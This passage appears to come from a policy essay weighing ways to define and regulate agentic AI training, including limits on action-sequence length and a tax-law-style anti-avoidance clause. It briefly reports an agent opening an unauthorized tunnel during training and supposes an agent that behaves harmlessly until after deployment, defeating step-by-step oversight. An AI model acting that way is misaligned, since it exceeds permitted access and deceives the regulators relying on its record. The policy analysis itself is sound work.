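He argues that training compute is a poor guide to the abilities of agents that gain much of their ability by searching and planning while they run. Compute used at run time is also hard to regulate, because an agent can store results for later use and many copies can work in parallel. Dangerous states of the world are also hard to define or observe. By contrast, an agent's designers choose the set of actions available to it, and the agent can record the actions it takes.

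His simplest rule raises the limit on the length of an agent's action sequences in small steps. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator may treat sequences of T actions as low risk and permit them. Developers would submit a list of the agent's possible actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence from shorter sequences. They could count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and leave out the model's reasoning. When several agents pass results to one another, their actions would count together.

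The limit would not affect Instruction Pre-Training, since training it involves no actions. It would not affect AliceAI's training or release either, but anyone who ran the model as an agent would have to comply with the limit. On Yandex's generated database tasks, the agent model GLM-5.2 averaged 12.6 steps for easy tasks and 26.8 for hard ones. If each step counts as an action, a limit of 20 would allow the typical easy task but interrupt the typical hard one.

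Osogami's proposal focuses on deployment, but ROME's agent opened its unauthorized tunnel while still in training. The draft covers the RL run only because it adds "or in training".

Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and stop at the limit, but a counter is easy to remove. Yandex has released AliceAI's parameters, for example, so anyone can run them with software that doesn't count. He acknowledges that his approach can't prevent malicious use and would rely on legal penalties. He also has no solution for agents that happen to build on one another's work without coordinating.

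A clean record at one length doesn't show that the next small extension is safe. Osogami notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date after its deployment. Such an agent would have a perfect record at every length, and the regulator would keep raising the limit. His method still slows the growth of autonomy, as he intends.

Even so, a limit on operation covers two cases that definitions based on training miss. One is a model made much more capable by tools and surrounding software, which Epoch AI points out can happen without any further training. The other is a base model that someone has turned into an agent by prompting alone.

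### Purpose and substance

The last approach keeps an existing restriction and adds a clause against avoiding it:

> The regulator may treat any training as restricted training, whatever its name or order, if it has substantially the same effect and the developer arranged it mainly to avoid the restriction.

Tax law has long dealt with people who meet the wording of a definition while defeating its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had created a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that she could receive the shares through what the statute called a reorganization and pay less tax. She had followed the wording, but the United States Supreme Court ruled against her because the plan had no business purpose and was not a reorganization in substance.

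In 2010, Congress wrote a related test into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax.

If a regulator applied the same two conditions to training under a rule that restricts agentic SFT and RL, the main rule would cover the RL run without the extra clause. Cheng and colleagues would pass because they wanted a better base model and had no restriction to avoid. Yandex would also pass. Its last stage greatly improved the model, and its experiments gave the company a technical reason to put that data last.

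The clause therefore fails where it matters most, against developers that want to avoid the rule. Early agentic training is often good engineering, as *TrajLong*'s reading exercises were, so these developers can nearly always give a plausible reason for it.

Tax law also offers a basis for comparison that a training rule would lack. The judges in *Gregory* could compare the taxpayer's plan with an ordinary business reorganization. A regulator who wants to look past the name of a training stage needs an equally clear idea of what restricted training is in substance. If the main rule defines it only by phase, a regulator applying the clause has no such standard to use.

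A developer's behaviour could still reveal its motive. If a company has used its trajectories in SFT for years and moves them to mid-training the month after a restriction takes effect, its internal messages and experiments should show why. The clause could also drop motive and apply whenever the effect is the same. That would catch more evasion, but it would turn the clause into a test of ability or content, and honest developers would be less certain what they may do.

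### Comparing the definitions

The table applies the draft wordings to the three runs and sets out what each would require of a regulator.

| Definition | Coverage of the three runs | Over-inclusion | What the regulator must verify | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Very large models without agentic training | Compute across all stages | From the start of training, if the developer plans to exceed the threshold |
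| Agent trajectories at any stage | AliceAI and the RL run | Narrow, harmless agents and stray logs | What the data contains | Before or during training |
| Data generated or selected by results | AliceAI and the RL run | Tested code and perhaps other filtered data | Where each dataset came from | Before or during training |
| Ability after standard SFT | AliceAI and the model in the RL run | Capable models that nobody uses as agents | Scores on a reliable test, with access to the model | After training, or at checkpoints |
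| Length of autonomous operation | The RL run, and AliceAI when someone runs it as an agent | Long but harmless routine work | Records of actions and human approvals | While the system acts |
| Purpose and substance | The RL run, through the main rule | Developers with mixed motives | Effects and the developer's reasons | Usually after the developer has arranged the training |

Content and provenance rules can stop training before it begins only if the data already exists. An inspector can read AliceAI's stored trajectories before its last stage begins, but the attempts in the RL run did not exist when that run began. To act before such a run, a regulator would have to license the procedure that produces the data, including the starting model, the environments it may act in and how the developer scores its attempts.
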